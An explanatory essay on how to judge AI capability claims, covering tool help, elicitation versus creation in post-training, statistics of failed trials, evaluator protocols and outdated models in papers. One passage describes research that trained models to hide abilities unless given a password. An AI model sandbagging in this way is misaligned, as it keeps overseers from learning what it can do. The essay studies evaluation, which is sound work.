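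Not every helpful prompt gives away the answer. Kojima and colleagues added the same sentence to every question, so it could not reveal any particular answer. The line that Anthropic added for Claude 2.1 instructed the model to quote the most relevant sentence but didn't identify that sentence. A tester can guard against the Clever Hans effect by fixing the prompt before seeing the test questions and having a program mark the answers.

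Automatic feedback can still contain hints. In Kambhampati's own generate-and-check loop, a validator shows the model which precondition failed. This helps the model, but the validator doesn't need a solution to do it, so the model still has to find one.

Kambhampati's second objection concerns memory rather than hints. aiguide's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains what he calls "approximate retrieval", in which a model may never have seen a question but can still piece together the answer from similar ones in its training data. Fixing the prompt in advance does not prevent this. Only unfamiliar tasks can distinguish such retrieval from working out a solution.

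### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" although they know the right word. They also get lost in long nested sentences because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction between what a system knows and what it does. Psychologists who study infants and animals routinely use this distinction. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop toys because they can't control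 their hands well.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they can't make the sounds, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to master it is much better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

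Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer: limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For the Tower of Hanoi, the second would mean asking people to write down 511 moves without seeing any discs or crossing anything out, and many would make a mistake. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation".

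The third would mean showing the model the current position before every move or two, as a person at the table would see it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did roughly this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it still failed at about eight discs, a result more like Nim's than the infants'.

The Python result is harder to classify. If the ability being tested is knowing the procedure, the interpreter removes an obstacle, much as the floating objects meant infants didn't have to use their hands. But Apple's researchers were asking about exact computation, which consists of carrying out the steps. Success with Python doesn't show that a model can do that unaided, just as writing down 20 digits doesn't show that a person can hold them in their head.

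### What counts as an obstacle

To apply Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to a machine, psychologists need a definition of competence that doesn't assume humanlike knowledge. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets that standard in a test. They argue that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but tend to accept its failures as evidence that it lacks competence, and they call the second habit "auxiliary oversight".

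They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence. The last column applies each to the Tower of Hanoi:

| Obstacle | Example from Millière and Rathkopf | Possible counterpart in the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demands of the task | Models often do worse when they must say which sentence is grammatical than when testers compare the sentences' probabilities | Having to write every move in an exact format |
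| Too little computation | With a few internal steps, a model filled a gap in a sentence with "jars"; with more, it chose "glow sticks", the right answer | A token budget too small for the list of moves |
| Interference from another process | A network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but memorised answers still got in its way | A memorised solution intruding on a puzzle with altered rules |

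The jars example makes a strong case because the same weights did all the extra computation. In another example, a student who fails to solve a problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper also does all the thinking. With a Python interpreter, a second program carries out the steps, so success with more tokens is better evidence about the model itself than success with Python.

Millière and Rathkopf also discuss the altered-alphabet analogies, where GPT-4 did much better once it could count by running code. They are sympathetic to the view that counting was an obstacle rather than part of analogical reasoning. Their criterion is whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts.

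By this criterion, the failure at nine discs looks like a real limit on working through the puzzle in text. DeepSeek-R1 solved seven discs by keeping track of the positions and applying the rules, and this process seems to have broken down at nine. The criterion gives a different answer about whether the model knows the method, because a model can write a correct recursive program without tracking any discs.

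They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a solution is genuine only if the system reaches it as a person would. In their view, a model that had memorised a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no human uses that method. A program that works for any number of discs is general in this sense, though that doesn't show whether the model worked it out or recalled it from training.

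### A model that succeeds when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition that testers can apply. A model can do X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to do X. A model "tries" to do X when the aim of doing X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has intentions.

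Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies "57", which is correct. To find out whether it was adding, the tester makes two kinds of change:

1. A change that should alter the answer, such as replacing 23 with 24. If the model still outputs 57, it wasn't adding.
2. A change that should make no difference, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign. If the answer changes anyway, it probably wasn't adding either.

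This definition excludes prompts that contain the answer, which removes a difficulty with claims about every possible set-up. It also separates two ways prompts help. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples mainly get a model to attempt the right task, while a chain of thought makes its attempts more likely to succeed. On their account, safety training that suppresses an ability mostly makes the model less likely to try.

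Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and architecture, and treat the software around it, including anything that runs its code, as background conditions. On this view, DeepSeek-R1 can solve the Tower of Hanoi with nine discs, provided it was trying to. If it is asked for ten discs, its program should print 1,023 moves, and it should do equally well if the discs are called "plates". A tougher check would be to allow moves only between neighbouring pegs, which raises the minimum for nine discs to 19,682 moves. A model reciting the textbook program would break this rule.

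The definition is less useful when the tool is very powerful. If a tool could solve any planning problem from a plain description, the model would only have to pass the description on. The output would change with the number of discs and stay the same when the names changed, so the model would pass the test even though the tool had chosen every move. GPT-4 was close to this position when the planner Fast Downward did the planning for it.

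Harding and Sharadin think that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it makes sense to count it as part of a new model. They regard the exact boundary as largely a matter of convention and recommend including whatever stays the same across all evaluations. Their account therefore deals well with prompts that give away the answer but doesn't settle how much credit a model deserves for work done by a tool.

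### Behaviour already within reach

A similar dispute concerns post-training, the training a model receives after learning from its initial collection of text. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) ask whether such training brings out abilities or creates them. Their answer depends on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with limited sampling, search and computation. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creation if it adds new ones.

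The word "practically" matters because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. In principle, it could produce anything.

The mathematics shows how a large improvement can come from elicitation alone. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y before training and R(y) the reward for it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a constant β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point, and the ideal result of training is

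q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers a and b, this gives

q(a)/q(b) = p(a)/p(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000, all other answers are equally wrong, and the correct answer earns 10β more reward. Training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 96%. The score rises sharply, but the model could already produce the answer before training. If the starting probability had been one in a billion, the same training would have raised it only to about 1 in 45,000.

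Li and Liu sort post-training into four situations according to how hard the behaviour is to reach:

| Before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|
| The model already does it often | Make it more reliable |
| The model does it rarely, but repeated sampling finds it | Raise its probability |
| Success requires a chain of unlikely steps | Change how the model searches, for instance with tools or rewards for good intermediate steps |
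| The model effectively never does it | Supply new information, or start from a different model |

The first two are elicitation, the third is near the boundary between elicitation and creation, and the fourth requires creation. A tester can look for the second by sampling the model many times without further training, as Greenblatt did when he had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each ARC puzzle.

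A behaviour within reach may still be too rare to count as an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks by a model's chance of success within a limited amount of computation. Below a tiny threshold, success is effectively impossible, and above a higher one, the model is reliable. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries could fall between the two thresholds. It would then lack a stable capability by the paper's definition, though Li and Liu would say the answer is within its reach.

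For the Tower of Hanoi, the proposal works best when the model writes the moves itself. In Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, so it could already produce a complete list of correct moves. Training that only made it do so more often would count as elicitation. The nine-disc case is less clear. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 25 attempts about 28% of the time, so zero successes can't show that the model was unable to solve the puzzle.

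The proposal is less helpful when the tester adds an interpreter, because there is no training to classify. Li and Liu still list tool use among the things that can extend a model's reach. By that standard, the set-up elicited the program, which DeepSeek-R1 could already write, and created the ability to produce a correct list of 511 moves. But that treats the printed list as the model's own behaviour, which the sceptics deny. Li and Liu also say that accessible support has no single agreed measure and depends on the budget, so a behaviour that is out of reach with ten samples may be within reach with 10,000.

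### Correct answers with missing reasons

A tool can raise a model's score while making its reasoning worse. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gathered 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not enough, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter.

Researchers were looking for a fault they call "tool-induced myopia". For example, a model asked for the smallest value of an expression might use Python to try thousands of inputs and report the smallest result. The answer may be right, but the model hasn't shown that no other input gives a smaller one.

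The researchers assessed reasoning only on problems where the final answer was correct. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without code and chose the one with fewer errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing.

| Model | Correct, no code | Correct, with code | Comparisons won with code | Missing steps, no code | Missing steps, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
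| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% | 45.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 52.8% |

The largest gain in correct answers, which the paper's summary highlights, was o4-mini's 19.3 points. The average gain was 5.5 points. The two models that gained most, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, were the only ones whose solutions with code won more than half of the comparisons, so by this measure the largest gains did not come with worse reasoning.

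Two other measures do support the researchers' conclusion. Every model left out more of the reference steps when it had code. A model trained to grade individual steps also gave lower average scores to solutions written with code, and Claude Opus 4's average fell from 77.9 to 57.8. But a sound solution may skip reference steps because it takes another route, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge. Code may also have let models solve harder problems, where the reasoning is harder to get right anyway.

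The reasoning got worse as models made more tool calls, though this too may be partly because those problems were harder. The researchers found the fault in 54.3% of the solutions they checked by hand, but they had chosen solutions that looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't show how common the fault is overall.

When GPT-4.1 was told to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically, GPT-5 preferred these solutions slightly more often than the ordinary ones with code, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% without code. Much of the tool's small benefit apparently came from answers that the model could compute but not derive.

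Running a program can show that a list of moves solves the Tower of Hanoi, but not that 2^n − 1 moves is the minimum for every n. With three discs, a program can search all 27 arrangements and confirm that seven moves is the shortest solution, but a general proof needs the argument about freeing the largest disc. DeepSeek-R1's success in Python is therefore evidence that it can obtain a solution, and only weak evidence about whether it could justify one.

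### Three questions about any kind of help

Three questions can clarify how much a particular prompt or tool contributes. What information does the help contain? Does it work on tasks that its designers had not seen? And does a much weaker model gain as much from it? These are the answers for four earlier cases:

| Help | Information it contains | New tasks | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naptime's debugger and Python, for security exercises | General tools, with no solutions | Many exercises were randomly generated | With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.19 to 0.21 and GPT-4 Turbo from 0.20 to 1.00 |
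| Python, for Blocks World | Nothing about the puzzle | New sizes of a familiar puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 solved 1 of 5 puzzles at each size, and R1 solved them all |
| MAKER's rule, for the Tower of Hanoi | The whole strategy | Any number of discs, but no other puzzle | A small model without reasoning training was enough |
| GPT-5.6's notes, for ARC-AGI-3 games | What GPT-5.6 had written about the games | Unclear for games not in the notes | A small Gemini model rose from 37.33% to 96.42% |

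Naptime and Python mostly let the stronger models use abilities that the weaker ones lacked. MAKER's rule and GPT-5.6's notes supplied much of what the tasks were meant to test.

A tester who asks only the third question can be misled. Hu and Frank found that awkward test formats hurt small models' performance more, so a clearer format may help those models most without revealing any of the answer. A weak model may also gain nothing from a tool that solves the whole task, because it can't write a valid request.

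A better comparison replaces the model with the simplest program that can use the help. A few lines of code can follow MAKER's rule through all 1,048,575 moves, so the rule left very little for the model to work out. For Naptime, the comparison would be a program that tries random inputs until something crashes. If that program did nearly as well as GPT-4 Turbo, less of the result would be due to the model.

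### The bare model and the whole system

Whether Python revealed an ability or supplied one depends on which ability someone claims for DeepSeek-R1:

| Claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| With an interpreter, it can solve nine discs | Supported: 5 of 5 attempts |
| It can write a program that solves nine discs | Supported: the programs it wrote gave correct solutions |
| It can write out the 511 moves without running code | Not supported: 0 of 5 with a direct prompt and 0 of 5 with a scratchpad |
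| It could work out the method for a puzzle it had never seen | Unknown, because the standard program is probably in its training data |

The first claim is about a system, and the others are about the model. The second and third are not always true together. Koplow and colleagues showed this with small models that could not carry out a working program given in the prompt. Even so, a model that writes a program has done that part itself, even if it needs an interpreter to run it.

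*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. On that view, DeepSeek-R1's success with Python and its failure without it are both facts about what the model can do.

Harding and Sharadin add that claims about a model differ from claims about its users. Inexperienced programmers might create malware with the help of a model that couldn't create it alone. Someone assessing that risk should test the model with the best tools an attacker could get, because the harm is the same whether the model or the debugger found the flaw. To find out whether DeepSeek-R1 can devise a method, a researcher should instead give it an unfamiliar puzzle and an interpreter, then look at the program it writes.

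## How much should one published failure count as evidence?

One correct run was enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 could solve the nine-disc Tower of Hanoi with Python. Its failures in plain text are weaker evidence that it can't solve the puzzle without tools.

In 2020, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3, stated the general rule that sampling a model's answers "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

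The rule applies only to valid successes, because a model can also pass a test by guessing, by recalling a published answer, or because of a grading error. A failure can be good evidence that an ability is absent, though not proof. The evidence is stronger when a model that had the ability would have been less likely to fail.

### A worked example

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let h be the chance that the set-up hides the ability if it is present, and f the chance that a model without the ability fails. By Bayes' rule, one failure changes the probability to

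p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose p is 50% and f is 98%, with the other 2% covering lucky guesses and grading errors. Suppose also that a model that has the ability fails 60% of the time in a weak set-up, such as a single prompt with no room for reasoning, and 10% of the time in a strong one, with tools and carefully tested prompts.

| Set-up | Probability of the ability after one failure | After one success |
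|---|---|---|
| Weak | 38% | 95% |
| Strong | 9% | 98% |

In the weak set-up, a failure lowers the probability by 12 points, while a success raises it by 45. The two changes are nearly the same size in the strong set-up, so the gap is large mainly when testers have made little effort to help the model.

A faulty test also makes a success weaker evidence. If leaked answers let models without the ability pass 30% of the time, a success in the weak set-up raises the probability that the model has the ability to only 57%.

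The starting probability also matters. If a model has already done many similar tasks, so that p is 90%, one failure in the weak set-up lowers the probability to 85%, and one in the strong set-up lowers it to 48%. So a surprising failure by a capable model is a good reason to check the test.

Several failures are stronger evidence than one only if they could have different causes. Ten failures in ten unrelated weak set-ups would lower the probability that the model can do the task from 50% to below 1%. If all ten papers used the same awkward answer format, the last nine would add almost no evidence.

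Researchers rarely know h, the chance that a real test misses an ability the model has, but they can estimate it by testing models whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried several elicitation techniques on them. The share of cases in which a technique missed a hidden ability is an estimate of h. The estimate may not carry over to ordinary models, because an awkward question may hide an ability more or less thoroughly than a password does.

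### Zero successes in a few trials

With few trials, a failure may be bad luck. If a model succeeds at a rate r, it fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
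| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Each score of 0 out of 5 that Song and colleagues report on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore weak evidence by itself. But four models got the same result on several sizes of puzzle, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs may not be. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out a problem with setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Suppose a question has a one-token answer, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and one wrong answer 45%. At temperature 0 it will give the wrong answer every time, so a thousand runs are no more informative than one. At temperature 1 it would be right 40% of the time. Longer tasks are less predictable, and METR (2024)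 reports that agents' results could vary widely between runs even at temperature 0.

Whether a success rate counts as low depends on the use. A 3% rate may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times and see at once which attempt worked, but 45% would be too low for an office that files each expense claim once.

In its example protocol for testing dangerous abilities, METR recommends repeating the whole set of tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below the level of concern. If it doesn't, the evaluator should treat the model as above that level. The protocol also requires a statistical correction for stopping early, because an evaluator who checks after every round has several chances to see a low result by luck.

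### When "not yet elicited" becomes an excuse

Someone who believes in a model's abilities can answer any failure by saying that nobody has found the right prompt yet. If no result could count against this reply, it is not a useful claim about the model.

Both sides can avoid this by naming the set-ups they mean and the effort they allow. METR's basic criterion for adequate elicitation is that another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score on the test tasks. A sceptic might predict that no skilled team will get a given model above 20% on a given test within a month. Someone who disagrees should say which set-up they expect to work, and accept its failure as evidence against their view. In the worked example, failures in two unrelated strong set-ups would lower the probability from 50% to about 1%. An untried set-up might still succeed, but there would be little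 reason to expect it.

Claims that a better prompt fixed a weakness need testing too. In 2020, a widely shared post by Kevin Lacker showed GPT-3 giving serious answers to nonsense questions. Other users replied with a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer nonsense with "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a version of this prompt with three added examples and the option of answering "I don't know", and published every question he ran with it. GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones.

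Davis had predicted the first of these errors and wrote his own questions, so his results don't measure how often GPT-3 would make that error in general. They do reveal a gap in the original reply. A model that rejects every question would pass a test made up only of nonsense questions, so a fair test of the prompt also needs sensible ones.

### How evaluators look for a good set-up

Organisations that test for dangerous abilities have a strong reason to avoid missing one, and several have published procedures for elicitation. METR's has four main steps:

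1. Divide the tasks into a development set and a test set.
2. Improve the fine-tuning, prompts and scaffold, using only the development set.
3. Run the model on the test set, with enough repetitions and a large enough token budget.
4. Read the record of every run that fell short of full marks, and check whether the task, the scoring or the software caused the failure.

The separate test set is needed because picking the set-up with the best score tends to overstate performance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the true success rate with each is 50%. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average through luck alone. On new tasks, that prompt would average 50%.

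The fourth step requires judgement. Some failures are spurious, meaning they are easy to fix and don't come from a lack of ability. If a bug cuts off the instructions, for example, an evaluator can reasonably fix it and rerun the task. But a hint that helps with only one task may contain part of the solution. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that the method can overestimate a model's ability if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

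METR expects success rates to approach 100% as tasks get easier. So if a model fails simple tasks about as often as hard ones, the answer format or the tools may be at fault.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the institute's researchers run these experiments. They start with a baseline to measure how much each change helps, and run a small pilot study. They keep test answers out of the material they use for development, fix obvious failures, and try the prompting techniques that might help, including chain of thought. They also report techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

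A common standard for such reports would let readers judge how hard the testers had tried. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to record every change to a set-up, the reason for it and its effect on the score. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It also advises evaluators to always grade different models by the same rules, though they may need to give each model a different prompt to find out what it can do.

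### When to stop looking

Evaluators can't try every set-up, so they need a reason to stop. As one safeguard, METR recommends a minimum budget of twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If a job takes eight hours at $100 an hour, the model should have at least $1,600 worth of computation.

Evaluators can then raise the budget until the score levels off, as METR did with Claude Code. A different set-up might still score higher, as happened when researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on two chess formats.

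The right amount of effort also depends on who would be using the model. The AI Security Institute considers what attackers with different levels of technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing power could do. A result that took a week of expert work may be poor evidence of what a beginner could do with the model, and a failure after ten minutes of prompting should not reassure anyone that a well-funded group would also fail.

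METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of OpenAI's o1 models in the time it had access to them. Small changes to the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. When an evaluator runs out of time like this, the best score so far should be reported only as a lower bound.

### Old models in new papers

Even a careful failure report may describe a model that is out of date by the time the report is published. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) looked at ten randomly chosen papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years.

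Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time, but he argues that some of these researchers could easily have tested newer models. Models such as DeBERTa worked in nearly the same way as BERT, so the same analysis would usually have run on them without changes. The results could have been very different, since on one test of everyday reasoning BERT did slightly worse than chance while DeBERTa scored 96%.

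Delays are shorter now, though they vary a great deal. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. Even so, the newest models tested in three preprints that appeared on 15 July 2026 were about 455 to 722 days old. Of the 40 publications, 35 included a model family that already had a public successor, and only seven identified the exact version of the model.

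Medical studies have been testing increasingly old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the newest model family in a study was on average 6.08 quarters old, or about 18 months. Some increase is expected, because a model family with no new releases gets three months older every quarter. If medical researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. They did move to newer models, but more slowly than developers released them.

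A small model released last month may be weaker than a large one from last year, so Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared models by ability rather than age. They used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that tested language models, and rated the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the strongest one available at the time of the test, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

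The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points assuming no delay and 3.83 assuming a one-year delay. In the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52. Researchers do test models that are behind the best available, but the headline figure may considerably exaggerate the gap.

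The same audit found that papers often omit details a reader would need to judge a failure. Among papers with full text available, 21.2% of those testing a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools reported whether it had any. Yet about 52.5% of abstracts in the whole collection drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how minor handicaps can combine. If nine features of a set-up each cut a model's performance by 10%, and their effects are independent, 39% of the performance remains. In practice the effects interact, so that figure can't be applied to a real paper.

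Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant difference in strength between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions and those tested in papers with positive ones. Even so, relying on an old model weakens a negative conclusion more than a positive one, because a newer model can usually do what the older one did but may also succeed where it failed.

### Why famous reversals don't give a base rate

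The cases in earlier sections can't show what share of reported failures disappear under a better set-up, because researchers mostly retest failures that attract attention. Several replications of the Apple study appeared within months, while a paper about an obscure task may never get one.

Bowman identifies a related bias in which results get retested. Developers tend to repeat earlier successes with each new generation of models to show progress, but nobody has the same reason to retest old failures. A report of a failure can therefore remain in the literature, and in the introductions of later papers, long after it has stopped being true.

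The known cases could overstate how often better set-ups reverse a reported failure if researchers mostly retest famous ones. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 failure reports, 50 of them famous, and better set-ups would reverse 60% of the famous ones and 10% of the rest. The true reversal rate is 12.5%. But if researchers retest 40 famous reports and 10 others, they should see about 25 reversals in 50 attempts, or 50%.

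The bias could also make the estimate too low. Famous failures attract careful critics, and the researchers who reported them may have tried harder to rule out simple mistakes. Obscure reports may rest on a single prompt and an old model. If 90% of the obscure failures would reverse, the true rate would be 88.5%, but the same 50 retests would give an estimate of 66%.

Selective sharing makes the evidence even harder to judge. Someone who finds a prompt that works will probably post it, while someone who tries ten prompts without success may not bother. But the commenter on GPT-3 observed that while people like to share good samples of a model's output, critics like to share bad ones even more.

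None of the studies of model age measures how often reported failures disappear on retesting. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they stress that a finding is not false just because the model tested was far from the best. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* adds that few publications linked an original test to a successor model. To find the rate, researchers would have to retest a random sample of failure reports. Testing the original models in better set-ups would estimate how often the claims were wrong to begin with, and testing current models in the original set-ups would estimate how often the claims no longer hold. Many companies withdraw old models, so the first test may often be impossible unless researchers choose models whose weights are public.

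### Questions to ask of a failure report

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The last point matters because test designers sometimes keep only the questions that a certain model gets wrong. A model that answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly would then score zero on the remaining 50, and similar models would also do badly, so the scores wouldn't measure general ability.

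His main example is a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. They showed that a simple program could add misleading text to the passages and fool many of the best systems of the time, though not people. Later researchers ran newer models on the same two sets of altered passages. The scores here give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one:

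| Model | Year | Original passages | Altered passages, harder set | Altered passages, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

These are the questions a reader could put to Jia and Liang's paper, or to any other report of a failure:

| Question | Answer for Jia and Liang |
|---|---|
| Which model failed, and how strong was it for its time? | Networks trained from scratch on SQuAD, including some of the best of 2017 |
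| Is the test valid, and can people pass it? | People were not fooled by the added text |
| Did the designers set out to trick the model? | Yes, so the scores don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary reading |
| Could bad luck explain the result? | Hardly, since ReasoNet lost 42 points across a whole set of questions |
| What else did the testers try? | Better prompts were not an option, because these systems took only a passage and a question |
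| Has anyone retested it, and what changed? | Yes, with newer models, which made about half as many errors |
| How far does the conclusion reach? | It holds for the systems tested, but later papers applied it to "current deep learning systems" |

The 2017 result is strong evidence about that year's systems. Bowman found a 2020 paper citing it as a fact about current models, though by then it was a poor guide to the best ones. The weakness had not disappeared, however. XLNet still lost 20 points on the harder set and 12 on the easier one.

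Bowman knew of no results on these passages from models newer than XLNet. Anyone repeating the test today should write new passages, because SQuAD has been public since 2016 and current models may have been trained on it. They should also run each model with and without a warning that some sentences may be irrelevant. If the warning alone removed the errors, the failure would be stronger evidence about the instructions than about the model's ability to read.
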